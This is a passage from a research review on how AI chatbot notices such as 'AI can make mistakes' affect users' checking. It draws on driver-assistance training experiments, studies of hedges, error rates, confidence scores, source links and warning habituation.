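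Personal habits seem to explain part of this pattern. In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify*, participants' own tendency to check was the strongest influence on whether they checked the chatbot's answer, and some either always checked or never did, regardless of context. A notice is unlikely to change much for either group, so its effect probably depends on how many users are in between.

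In that experiment, people who knew more about chatbots did not check answers more often, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers think this is because they were better at judging both the chatbot's answer and the sources they consulted. A notice that persuades more people to check may therefore achieve little if they don't know what to compare the answer with.

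## Is it better to describe the system's limits or the user's task?

A chat footer has room for about ten words, so a deployer has to decide how many should describe the AI's limits and how many should tell the user what to do. The closest comparison of the two approaches comes from research on partly self-driving cars, whose drivers, like chatbot users, supervise a machine that usually works.

### Two videos about the same car

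Adaptive cruise control accelerates and brakes to keep a car at a safe distance from the one in front, and lane keeping assist steers it between the lane markings. A driver who uses both still has to watch the road and take over in situations the systems can't handle. Many don't watch closely. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023), a University of Toronto thesis, cites recordings of everyday driving in which people were five times as likely to browse on their phones with both systems on.

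Most training for these drivers copies the owner's manual, which lists situations where the systems may fail. Knowing a limit can help. In one simulator study that DeGuzman reviews, drivers who knew that cruise control does not react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they came up behind one. In another, drivers whose training played down the limits trusted the car more, watched the road less and took longer to take over.

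Manuals list dozens of limits, and drivers forget the ones they never encounter. Even drivers who remember the limits may not act on them. In a test-track experiment, drivers received a lesson on the system's limits and reminders in the car to keep their hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. Still, 30% of them failed to avoid an inflatable car in their path, and many of those had expected the system to handle it.

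DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez therefore tried telling drivers about their own task instead. They made two videos of about eight minutes each, both beginning with the same explanation of how the systems work. The *limitation-focused* video then went through 20 situations in which cruise control may fail and 21 in which lane keeping may fail, showing a still picture of each.

The *responsibility-focused* video showed only two failures, both acted out. In one, a driver is looking at a phone when a slower car cuts in, too close for the cruise control to brake in time, and they crash. The scene then repeats with the driver watching the road and braking. In the other, the lane markings disappear and the car drifts out of its lane, again with a distracted driver and then an attentive one.

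### What drivers said they would do

DeGuzman and Donmez first compared the videos online with 62 Canadian drivers. Half had used both systems at least five times, and half had never used them. The drivers watched 16 dashcam clips before the video, again right after it, and again at least four weeks later. For each clip, they described what they would do if their car's systems were on. The driver needed to take over in eight of the clips, and the systems could handle the rest.

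The researchers scored the answers with two measures from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how strongly they lean towards one response:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

*H* is the share of clips needing a takeover in which the driver takes over, and *F* is the share of the other clips in which she does. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes about 0.67. A driver who takes over in six of the eight clips that need it and two of the eight that don't has a *d′* (sensitivity) of 1.35 and a *c* (bias) of 0. If she instead takes over in seven of the clips that need it and four of those that don't, her sensitivity is similar, at 1.15, but her bias is −0.58 because she tends to take over whether or not she needs to.

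An AI notice could help users pick out the wrong answers, or it could just make them reject more answers, right or wrong.

The two videos worked equally well for teaching drivers to tell the two kinds of clip apart. Drivers who had never used the systems improved with either video and were still better at the follow-up, but experienced drivers did not improve significantly. Right after the videos, though, drivers who had seen the long list were more inclined to take over than those who had seen the two scenes. On a separate questionnaire, they were also more inclined to say that the systems would fail, even in situations where they should work. Neither difference was still significant at the follow-up.

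In the published version of this study, *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (ADAS stands for "advanced driver assistance systems"), DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) add that the list was associated with lower trust in situations the car could handle. That result is weaker than it sounds because the difference is an average over all three rounds of clips, including the round before anyone had seen a video, so the groups may have differed from the start. The paper's conclusion is also more cautious than its title, as they recommend only that researchers explore the responsibility approach further.

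The list may have put some newcomers off. Among drivers with no experience who saw it, 44% (about seven of 16) were less interested in using the systems afterwards, compared with 13% in each of the other groups. DeGuzman found no statistically significant link between interest and either the type of video or experience, but the interviews suggest why the list might put people off. One driver concluded, "you still have to pay full attention so it's like, what's the point?"

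Two other newcomers drew the opposite lesson from the list. Knowing where the systems would fail made them more comfortable doing other things everywhere else, which one compared to having a green light. A chatbot notice that names one weakness could have the same effect. Employees who read that the HR chatbot confuses carry-over limits may assume it is right about sick pay.

Drivers also had little chance to use what they had learned from the list. Of the 25 who had driven with the systems between the two sessions, only three reported encountering one of the systems' limits.

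### What drivers did

DeGuzman and Donmez then put 40 drivers in a simulator. Thirteen had seen the limitation video, 13 the responsibility video and 14 neither. Both videos now mentioned problems with cars changing lanes, but neither mentioned cars that brake suddenly. While driving, participants could also do a tablet task that resembled searching for a song. Drivers who looked away from the road for three seconds saw a warning icon and heard beeps a second later.

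Each driver faced eight traffic events. In one, a car stuck behind a slow truck pulled out in front of the driver. Attentive drivers could anticipate such events from clues, like the shrinking gap between the car and the truck. The cruise control could brake in time in half the events, and the driver had to act in the rest. The table shows how drivers who saw the responsibility video compared with the other two groups.

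| Drivers who saw the responsibility video | Compared with the limitation video | Compared with no video |
|---|---|---|
| Glances at the tablet of 3 seconds or more, before the clues appeared | 65% fewer | 75% fewer |
| The same, after the clues appeared | No clear difference | 84% fewer |
| Time spent looking at the clues | More | No clear difference |
| Moment of taking over | Sooner | Sooner |
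| Smallest gap to the vehicle ahead | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Trust in the systems and knowledge of their limits | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Drivers who watched the limitation video did no better on any measure of attention or takeover than drivers who watched no video. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), the journal version, summarises the results the same way.

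The 65% reduction in long glances is uncertain. The plausible range runs from 4% to 87%, and the estimate comes from the 20 seconds before the clues for each event appeared, under three minutes of driving per person. With more than 20 outcome measures in the study, a result that only just reaches significance (p = .04) could also be a fluke. The evidence that the responsibility group took over sooner than the limitation group is stronger (p < .001). But these drivers did not end up with a larger gap to the vehicle ahead, and the whole study had only 16 collisions, too few to analyse separately. The simulator results therefore show better supervision, but they don't show that the video would prevent crashes.

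The responsibility video seems to have changed what drivers did without changing what they knew or how much they trusted the car. The groups were small, so the study could have missed modest differences in trust. Still, a company that tested a notice only by asking users how much they trust the chatbot could miss a change in behavior like this one.

Drivers in the responsibility group also took over sooner in the sudden-braking events, which no video had mentioned. This is the best argument for user-focused wording, because watching the road protects against failures that nobody thought to list. DeGuzman also points out that software updates can change a car's system, while the driver's responsibility stays the same. A notice that lists a chatbot's faults can likewise go out of date when the chatbot is updated.

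The examples in the video also mattered. In the lane-change events, drivers who had seen the responsibility video looked at the tablet for less time than untrained drivers did, and their odds of getting ready early, for instance by moving a foot towards the brake, were 4.7 times as high. They had no such advantage in the braking events. DeGuzman suggests future training could add some information about limits to the message about responsibility.

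### How far the comparison carries over

An eight-minute video is very different from a line of text. The drivers watched it once and then drove in the same session, which lasted two and a half to three hours, so nobody knows whether the benefit would have lasted a month. The responsibility video was also livelier, with acted scenes instead of still pictures, and DeGuzman acknowledges that drivers may have paid more attention to it for that reason.

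Both videos showed the systems failing. The responsibility video also showed a consequence, a crash, and no group learned about the driver's job without seeing a failure. DeGuzman and Donmez therefore compared a long list of faults with an instruction backed by two vivid examples. "AI can make mistakes" is much shorter than the list of 41 faults, so it probably won't put users off as the list may have done, but it also gives them much less information than either video.

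Zheng, Mason and colleagues, in *Effect of roles and responsibility training* (2023), gave some drivers basic training from owner's manuals and gave others the same training plus an explanation of the driver's role. DeGuzman reports that drivers given the fuller training used the cruise control more and trusted it more. Older drivers trusted it less and had a higher workload than younger ones, but the fuller training narrowed the difference between the age groups. This suggests that explaining the driver's role can offset the discouraging effect of a list of limits, but more use is good only if drivers supervise the system properly.

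Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, studied a more advanced system that lets drivers do other things until the car asks them to take over. They divided 48 new drivers into three groups. The first learned only how to operate the system. The second also learned about its limits, the effects of distraction, and the driver's responsibilities under Chinese law. The third learned everything the second did and also practised taking over.

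Both groups with the extra lessons looked back at the road and took over faster than the basic group. Drivers who had practised also made fewer long glances away from the road and steered more smoothly. Trust did not differ between the groups. Every trained driver learned about limits and responsibilities together, so the experiment can't show which lesson helped. The gains from practice are more useful to deployers. An employer could have new staff look up one of the chatbot's answers in the leave policy, so that "Check the policy" later reminds them of something they have already done.

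### Reminders of a few words

Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, tested dashboard displays, whose text is closer in length to an AI notice. They showed videos of displays for seven systems to 37 employees of Germany's federal road research institute, none of whom worked in automotive engineering. One version had the kind of name carmakers use, such as "Premium Cruise". The other had a descriptive name, such as "Assisted Mode", and for most systems a short reminder of the driver's role, such as "Please supervise and correct".

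People who saw the descriptive names and reminders correctly identified their own role 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. They were not clearly better at saying which activities the system allowed, such as watching a film or taking a nap (53% against 44%, which could be due to chance). A short reminder can apparently make people aware that they are in charge without making clear what this requires of them, a weakness that "Check important info" shares.

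Czupi and Shi changed the names and added the reminders at the same time, so the reminders may not account for all of the improvement, although more than half of the people who saw them said they had used them to answer. The experiment measured only understanding. Czupi and Shi also describe earlier research by Tinga and colleagues, who compared a display of how reliable the car's system was with one of what the driver was required or allowed to do. The reliability display was easier to use and understand, but the task display gave people a clearer idea of which activities were allowed. So a user may need to know about the system to decide how much to trust it, and about her task to decide what to do next.

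A product's name can matter as much as the notice beside it. In an experiment that DeGuzman reviews, some drivers learned about a system called "AutonoDrive", with an optimistic description, and others learned about the same system as "DriveAssist", with a realistic one. Both sets of training materials listed the system's limits. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to expect the car to handle situations beyond its abilities, and spent more time with their hands off the wheel. Calling a chatbot "HR Expert" may similarly weaken the notice about its limits.

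### Which wording people like

The clearest comparison of the two kinds of wording among AI users measures which they prefer. Respondents to the survey by Kelley and colleagues preferred "Verify the results" to "AI can make mistakes". Of the people who marked each phrase, 80% found the instruction helpful and 60% found the warning helpful. In a longer text about AI, a sentence on why users should always check received 3.9 helpful marks for each unhelpful one, compared with 1.4 for "it can make mistakes".

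Kelley and colleagues conclude that companies should give clear advice on checking rather than vague, repeated warnings, and that new users may need more frequent reminders about mistakes. DeGuzman's survey of North American drivers is consistent with this. Among people who had never used driver assistance, those who knew more about its limits trusted it differently, but among owners this knowledge had no significant influence on trust.

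These ratings can't show which wording works better alone, because people read "Verify the results" right after "AI can make mistakes". The warning may have made the instruction seem sensible. Ratings may also fail to separate better material from worse. In DeGuzman and Donmez's online study, 61 of 62 drivers found their video helpful, whichever one they had seen.

Kelley's respondents also preferred positive wording, favouring phrases such as "constantly improving" and disliking "AI gets things wrong". A company that chose its notice by popularity would end up with something close to an advertisement. The survey was a joint project of the Ad Council, which produces American public service advertising, and Google, which sells AI products. The Ad Council's page on the survey, *GenAI Study*, reports that the most popular descriptions "communicate limitations without overemphasizing them". *Calibrating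 Trustworthiness in GenAI* (Woodruff, Feldmann and Thompson-Kuhn, 2026) also describes the project as a partnership with Google. Google benefits commercially if companies mention mistakes less often, though that is no reason to doubt the ratios.

The trials of chatbot notices don't settle the question either, because none of those by Kıyak, Bo, Nahar and their colleagues compared a system-focused sentence with a user-focused one on the same task. Bo, Wan and Anderson's user-focused reminder to "verify this information" and Nahar and colleagues' system-focused warning both had some success, but on different tasks.

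The best behavioural evidence therefore comes from outside AI. In Smith's experiment with computer memory, people followed a label that listed the steps and ignored one that only mentioned possible damage. In DeGuzman's driving simulator study, a video about the driver's job worked better than one listing the system's faults. Both results favour putting the user's task first when space is short. However, both are confounded, because the better label had pictures and the better video had acted scenes, so putting the task first is a reasonable default for deployers to test.

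### When instructions provoke resistance

User-focused wording also has drawbacks. People who feel that someone is restricting their freedom to choose may get annoyed and want the forbidden thing more, which psychologists call *reactance*. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people told a chatbot about an imagined plan, such as ordering a large pizza or watering the garden with a hose. The chatbot replied in one of three styles. The direct style was blunt, as in "You should not use a hosepipe." The polite style suggested an alternative with phrases like "you might consider". In the third style, the chatbot let a disapproving remark slip and then corrected itself.

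The direct chatbot provoked the most resistance and left people least willing to change their plans, while the polite one did best on both. But people found the polite chatbot unsurprising and dull, which would be a drawback for a notice that people already tend to overlook. Cox and colleagues measured only what people intended to do in imaginary situations.

In one experiment, a direct request followed by a reminder that the person was free to refuse seemed less threatening than a plain direct request or a polite one, and more people complied with it than with the other two. A deployer could try a similar notice, such as "Check the policy before you apply, or ask HR to do it for you."

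Reactance is probably a smaller problem for instructions to check than for bans. The chatbot in Cox and colleagues' experiment told people to give up something they wanted, whereas an employee told to "Check the policy before you apply" can still use the chatbot and book her holiday. "Verify the results" is blunt, but four in five people who marked it in Kelley and colleagues' survey found it helpful. "Do not use this chatbot for medical advice" is more like the hosepipe message, and a softer version with a reason and an alternative may work better.

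### When the instruction is really about blame

An instruction can also serve the company more than the reader. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" has the product as its subject, so the mistakes belong to the product. "You are responsible for checking all answers" makes the reader the subject, and an employee who books too many days off after reading it may feel the error was hers. Companies may prefer such wording for that reason. DeGuzman thinks carmakers would be more willing to distribute training that focuses less on the limits of their technology and more on the driver's responsibility. This could help the training reach more drivers, but it also means that a company's enthusiasm for user-focused wording is weak evidence that the wording helps users.

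Reminding people of their responsibility may still motivate them. Casner and Hutchins, who draw on airline pilot training in their recommendations for training drivers, want drivers to know that they "will likely be held responsible for whatever happens". DeGuzman expects this to deter people from tuning out. But a notice that says "You are responsible for the accuracy of your leave request" gives an employee a reason to be careful without telling her what to do, the way "Check the policy before you apply" would. Kelley and colleagues also warn against putting too much of the burden of accuracy on users.

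### When users can't do the check

User-focused wording will probably do less for chatbots than it did in the driving simulator, mainly because a chatbot's answer is harder to check. A driver told to watch the road only has to look up, which takes a second. An employee given a wrong holiday balance sees only a plausible number and has to look elsewhere for evidence that it is wrong.

One of Kelley's respondents wrote, "I would like to know how they want us to double check." Another wanted suggestions on how to do it quickly, since having to check seemed to defeat the purpose of AI. Kelley and colleagues also cite a survey in which office workers named lack of time as an obstacle to thinking critically about AI output, and a study finding that blind people who use generative AI in spreadsheets check its output in more complex ways than sighted users do. Following the notice "Verify the results"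 can therefore take one person a few seconds and another half an hour.

Sometimes the user can't check the answer. If the chatbot summarises a meeting that an employee missed and nobody took notes, she can't follow a notice like "Check important info", but a careful description of the chatbot's limits would at least help her judge how far to trust the summary. The deployer could also refer her to a person, as in "Ask someone who was there before you act on this." If there is nobody to ask, the only useful instruction left is not to rely on the answer, which is the kind of message that people in Cox and colleagues' experiment resisted most when it was blunt.

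## How precisely should a notice say where and how often the system fails?

A deployer needs to know more about the system's errors to write a notice more precise than "AI can make mistakes". The table lists the options from vague to precise, with examples for the holiday chatbot.

| Option | Example | What the deployer needs |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | "AI can make mistakes." | Nothing |
| Named weak area | "Often gets carry-over limits wrong." | Test results for each topic |
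| Error rate | "Wrong on about 1 in 10 leave questions." | Test results for typical questions |
| Cue on one answer | "I'm not sure, but I think it's ten days." | A measure of confidence that tracks errors |
| Source | A link to the right paragraph of the leave policy | A correct link for each answer |

Trials of general notices had weak and mixed results. More precise information has done better in several experiments, but it can also mislead people.

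### Naming a weak area

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked 225 American crowdworkers to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Each person labelled 30 items. Some worked alone, and some had help from an AI system that the researchers described as 90% accurate. Others had the same help plus *behaviour descriptions*, short notes on how the AI performs on a particular kind of item. Ten of the 30 items were of kinds on which the AI did much worse than usual. For these, the last group saw the AI's accuracy on that kind of item.

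The notes improved accuracy in two ways. People corrected the AI on items with a warning note, and they accepted its answers more often on items without one, where it was more accurate. A general notice can't do both, because it is the same under every answer. The comparison group also knew that the AI was 90% accurate, so the notes helped more than knowing the overall rate alone.

The notes did not always help. Cabrera and colleagues found that the effect depended on how obvious the AI's errors already were and on whether people could do better themselves. For example, someone who learns that an AI confuses two kinds of bird still has to tell them apart. The study had only 25 participants for each version of each task.

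Cabrera and colleagues recommend that such notes be actionable, simple and significant, meaning limited to errors that are common or have serious consequences. They also showed each note only on the items it applied to. An employee who asks about carry-over could likewise see only the note about carry-over, instead of having to remember it at the right moment, as a driver must after watching a video that lists 41 possible failures.

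Cabrera and colleagues defend describing a fault instead of fixing it, because developers who repair one fault in a model often cause others, and new training data can be expensive. This is a good argument for a bird classifier, but a weaker one for the holiday chatbot, which could retrieve the limit from the HR database. Naming a weak area makes most sense for faults that the deployer can't remove yet.

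A notice can also name questions that people shouldn't ask at all. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, taught Australians which health questions are riskier to ask ChatGPT. Asking "What is gout?" was lower-risk, while asking whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for his gout was higher-risk. Each of the 592 participants, who had all used ChatGPT and had no university education, watched an animation of nearly four minutes, looked at seven images with the same content, or saw an unrelated infographic about healthy eating. They then rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to ask ChatGPT various questions and how much they trusted it.

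| Average rating out of 5 | Animation | Images | Unrelated infographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to ask lower-risk questions | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Willingness to ask higher-risk questions | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Trust in ChatGPT | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

People who saw the infographic were less willing to ask the riskier questions than the safer ones, by 0.77 points. The animation roughly doubled that gap to 1.52 points. It lowered people's trust in ChatGPT but didn't put them off the safer questions, which is encouraging for deployers who worry that any mention of limits will scare users away.

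However, Ayre and colleagues measured only intentions, immediately after a lesson that participants could not skip. A one-line notice in a chat window would probably have less effect. The lesson also reflects what ChatGPT could do in early 2024, before it could draw on real sources, so the lesson's list of riskier questions may already be out of date.

### Stating an error rate

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested whether giving people a number for an AI's accuracy changes what they do. Participants read five transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two of them were lying. For each transcript, participants guessed who was honest, then saw an AI adviser's guess and could switch to it. The researchers used right and wrong guesses by GPT-4 to build three advisers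 that were right 20%, 40% and 60% of the time. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Only some participants knew how accurate their adviser was.

People who had the 20% adviser and didn't know its accuracy got fewer answers right than they had on their own. Those who knew its accuracy relied on it less and avoided this loss. The 60% adviser improved people's results by a similar amount whether or not they knew its accuracy. The 40% adviser didn't improve results even when people knew its accuracy.

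Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked people how good they expected the AI to be. They concluded that people relied too much on the poor advisers because they expected them to be better. If that is right, stating an error rate changes behaviour mainly when the rate is worse than users assume. An employee who already thinks the HR chatbot is right nine times in ten learns nothing new from a notice that gives the same figure.

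The experiment paired the 20% adviser mostly with transcripts that GPT-4 had got wrong. Participants did worse than chance on these by themselves, so the poor adviser came with harder material. Disclosure helped, but only enough to return people to the results they would have had without an adviser.

In an experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could make a decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor, in each of ten rounds. Some participants saw an accuracy score for each system, and others saw nothing about the systems' quality. The scores helped people avoid the poor systems, which raised performance unless most of the systems were poor. But the scores did not change how often people delegated.

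Another group saw scores for each system's accuracy and data quality, which together gave them complete information. These people also avoided the poor systems, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they would have by delegating every decision. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be part of the reason.

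Most employees have one chatbot at work, so they can't use an error rate to choose a better one. They can only decide whether to rely on the one they have, and the accuracy scores in this experiment didn't change how often people relied on AI.

An overall rate can also hide the errors that matter. Suppose employees ask the HR chatbot 100 questions, and it gets eight of the 20 about carry-over wrong and two of the other 80. "Wrong on about 1 in 10 questions" is accurate overall, but far too low for carry-over (40%) and too high for everything else (2.5%). Cabrera and colleagues avoided this problem by giving a separate rate for each weak area.

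### Marking a single answer

A *response-specific cue* is a signal attached to one answer or part of it. The simplest kind is a phrase of doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong, and could also use any other resource. For some of these participants, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw an impersonal hedge instead, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

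People who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for those who saw no hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9%, which was not significantly better than no hedges. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge, so the result does not establish that a notice should use "I". People who had no AI did best, with 74.2%.

An exploratory analysis splits the results by whether the AI's answer was right. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

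| What people saw | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 64.7% | 77.9% |
| AI answers, never hedged | 33.0% | 88.5% |
| First-person group: answers without a hedge | 43.6% | 92.2% |
| First-person group: answers with a hedge | 52.0% | 89.2% |
| Impersonal group: answers without a hedge | 32.8% | 94.8% |
| Impersonal group: answers with a hedge | 48.0% | 83.1% |

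The first-person hedges seem to have made people more careful in general, since people did better even on wrong answers without a hedge (43.6% against 33.0%). The impersonal hedges affected only the answers they appeared on, where they changed more decisions but also led more people to reject right answers. The margins of error are wide, so this pattern needs to be confirmed in another experiment.

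The table also shows roughly how accurate a hedge has to be. A first-person hedge gained 8.4 percentage points when the answer was wrong and lost 3.0 when it was right, so it improves the average only if more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong (3.0 divided by 11.4). For the impersonal hedge, which gained 15.2 points and lost 11.7, the threshold is about 44%. If a chatbot that is right nine times in ten hedged at random, only about 10% of its hedged answers would be wrong, well short of both thresholds. It would have to hedge mostly on the answers most likely to be wrong.

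Hedges that follow the model's confidence can do this to some extent. UC Irvine (2025) describes experiments in which Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people answers to exam-style questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. With ordinary answers, people overestimated the AI's accuracy. When the researchers added wording that matched the model's internal confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"), people's confidence followed the wording, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiments measured people's judgement, not whether they would check the doubtful answers.

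In Kim and colleagues' study, people in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. One participant wrote that they looked at the links when the AI hedged, but that when it seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time." The hedges were random, so answers without them were no more likely to be correct.

### Scores for the whole answer, each step or each word

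A chatbot's answer often contains several claims, some more doubtful than others, so a notice could mark each one separately. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail with 192 participants and eight hard medical questions, half of which the AI answered wrongly. One group saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram of the answer's reasoning with a score for each step, and a third saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red. A fourth group saw no scores. Everyone could click on links in the answer or search the web, and the researchers recorded both.

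None of the scores improved accuracy. People without scores got 65.7% of the questions right, and the other groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often overall (73.0%, compared with 67.4% without scores), though a warning should do the opposite. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

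The diagram led people to check less often but choose what to search for more carefully. They clicked a link on 31.8% of answers, compared with 55.7% for people without scores, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They searched for about one in six right answers and one in three wrong answers, whereas people without scores did not search significantly more for one kind than for the other. Much of the drop in searching therefore came from right answers, which didn't need it.

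People with the diagram also clicked links nearly twice as often on wrong answers as on right ones, but they clicked less than people without scores. Villavicencio and colleagues think the diagram partly replaced outside checking, because people felt they could judge the answer from the scores alone. The scores are a poor replacement for checking the leave policy, because they come from the same model that made the error.

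People who saw a single score for the whole answer also checked selectively. They said they had searched the internet for about 40% of right answers and just over half of wrong ones. However, they reported using the answer's own links more often when the answer was right. Selective checking did not lead to more correct answers in either group, perhaps because the questions were too hard. One participant reported carefully checking everything and still got half the questions wrong.

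The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the displays also differed in how they looked and how the researchers calculated the scores. The researchers left the scores uncalibrated to match what they expected real systems to show. Calibrated scores might have worked better.

Users also disagree about what a score means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who use AI chatbots and showed them designs with labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had "double-checked", so users didn't need to check again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

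A notice that gives a number needs to make clear what the number counts, as is true when describing the risks of medicines. If the deployer has run the tests, the notice could say "In our tests, 17 out of 20 answers like this were correct" instead of "85% confidence," which leaves that unclear.

Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers carried a confidence label or percentage, some carried source icons, and some carried neither. These cues had little effect on people's impressions. On a five-point scale, people rated answers with a high-confidence cue at 3.77 for accuracy and those with a low-confidence cue at 3.62. Accuracy ratings for right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, although one wrong answer gave five times the correct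 starting dose of the drug.

Each person saw only one answer and had nothing to decide, so the experiment can't show whether the cues would have led anyone to check. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people about how they check AI answers. Looking things up online and reading the AI's sources were among the most common methods, and asking the AI how confident it was was among the least common.

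### Linking to a source

A link gives the user evidence from outside the chatbot, which a confidence score can't. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports an experiment with 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot.

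| The chatbot's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

The links raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten, which is what a notice should do. The explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

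Explanations mislead because a language model can write a fluent argument for either answer. The researchers got explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct, and it usually wrote a plausible paragraph. Steyvers and colleagues also found that people were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. An explanation helped people catch an error only if it visibly contradicted itself. One answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

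A link works differently because the linked page doesn't depend on the chatbot's argument. In a smaller study by the same team, one participant asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted the answer until a source showed the mistake.

Most participants in the main experiment (189 of 308) never clicked on a link, though. On questions the chatbot got wrong, people answered only 37.0% correctly even when they clicked, compared with 24.2% when they had links but didn't click. They also took about twice as long when they clicked. People chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful participants were more likely to do so.

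The experiment also used unusually good links. The researchers checked that they were real and relevant, and the linked pages tended to be accurate. Warren and colleagues' interviewees described chatbot links to pages that didn't exist. The interviewees preferred designs that quoted the relevant passage, because this made checking quicker. If the holiday chatbot answered "ten" and showed the sentence "Employees may carry over up to five days" underneath, an employee could catch the error without clicking.

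### What an unmarked answer tells the user

When precise cues mark only some answers, people may take the absence of a mark as approval. This was useful in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, because the AI was more accurate on the items without a note. It would do harm if the deployer had missed a weak area. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study made this mistake by trusting answers that sounded confident, but as a group, people who saw impersonal hedges did no worse on unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge.

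Links can have the opposite effect. Some participants in the 2025 experiment were suspicious when a link was missing, and one called it "a red flag". Others said that the mere presence of links made an answer more believable. Judging answers this way is reasonable only if the chatbot provides links when it has good evidence and leaves them out when it doesn't. A chatbot that attaches links to everything, including pages that don't support the answer, would mislead these users.

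Whether a cue helps overall therefore depends on how many errors it misses. Suppose employees check 25% of the HR chatbot's wrong answers when there is no cue. With a cue, they check 60% of the marked wrong answers but only 10% of the unmarked ones. If the cue marks 60 of every 100 wrong answers, employees check 40 (36 marked and four unmarked), which is better than 25. If it marks only 20, they check 20 (12 marked and eight unmarked), which is worse than having no cue. At these made-up rates, the cue helps only if it marks more than 30% of the errors.

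Each false alarm also uses up some of the time employees are willing to spend on checking. In an experiment, Warren and colleagues found that people lost more trust after learning that an answer was wrong if the answer had come with a high-confidence cue. They suggest that designers err on the side of low confidence.

A deployer could also state what a missing warning means, for example "Answers without a warning can be wrong too." None of these experiments tested such a line, and it would bring back the general notice that the cues were supposed to improve on. But it would have the more specific purpose of keeping people from assuming that an answer without a warning is guaranteed to be correct.

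## Why do people stop noticing warnings, and what slows this?

An employee who has used the HR chatbot for three months may no longer act on its notice, even if she did on her first day. She may have stopped seeing the line of small type, because people respond less to something they see repeatedly (*habituation*). She may still read the notice but discount it, because the chatbot's answers have nearly always been right. Or she may have forgotten what she learned in training about the chatbot's trouble with carry-over limits, because she has never seen it get one wrong.

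A remedy for one cause of ignored warnings may not fix another, and can make it worse. A new design may get users to look at a notice again, but it won't persuade them to check if they have learned that checking is usually a waste of time. Frequent reminders help against forgetting but speed up habituation.

### Seeing the same warning every day

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured habituation by scanning people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that. It declined much less when the warnings were *polymorphic*, meaning that their appearance changed from one showing to the next.

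In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days to find out whether attention recovers after a break. Each day, participants saw 160 warnings and 100 pictures of ordinary software, for three seconds each. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others appeared with a picture symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. An eye tracker showed that people's gaze came to rest on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention faded more slowly for the warnings that changed. It also recovered a little overnight, but not enough to make up for the loss, and by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery.

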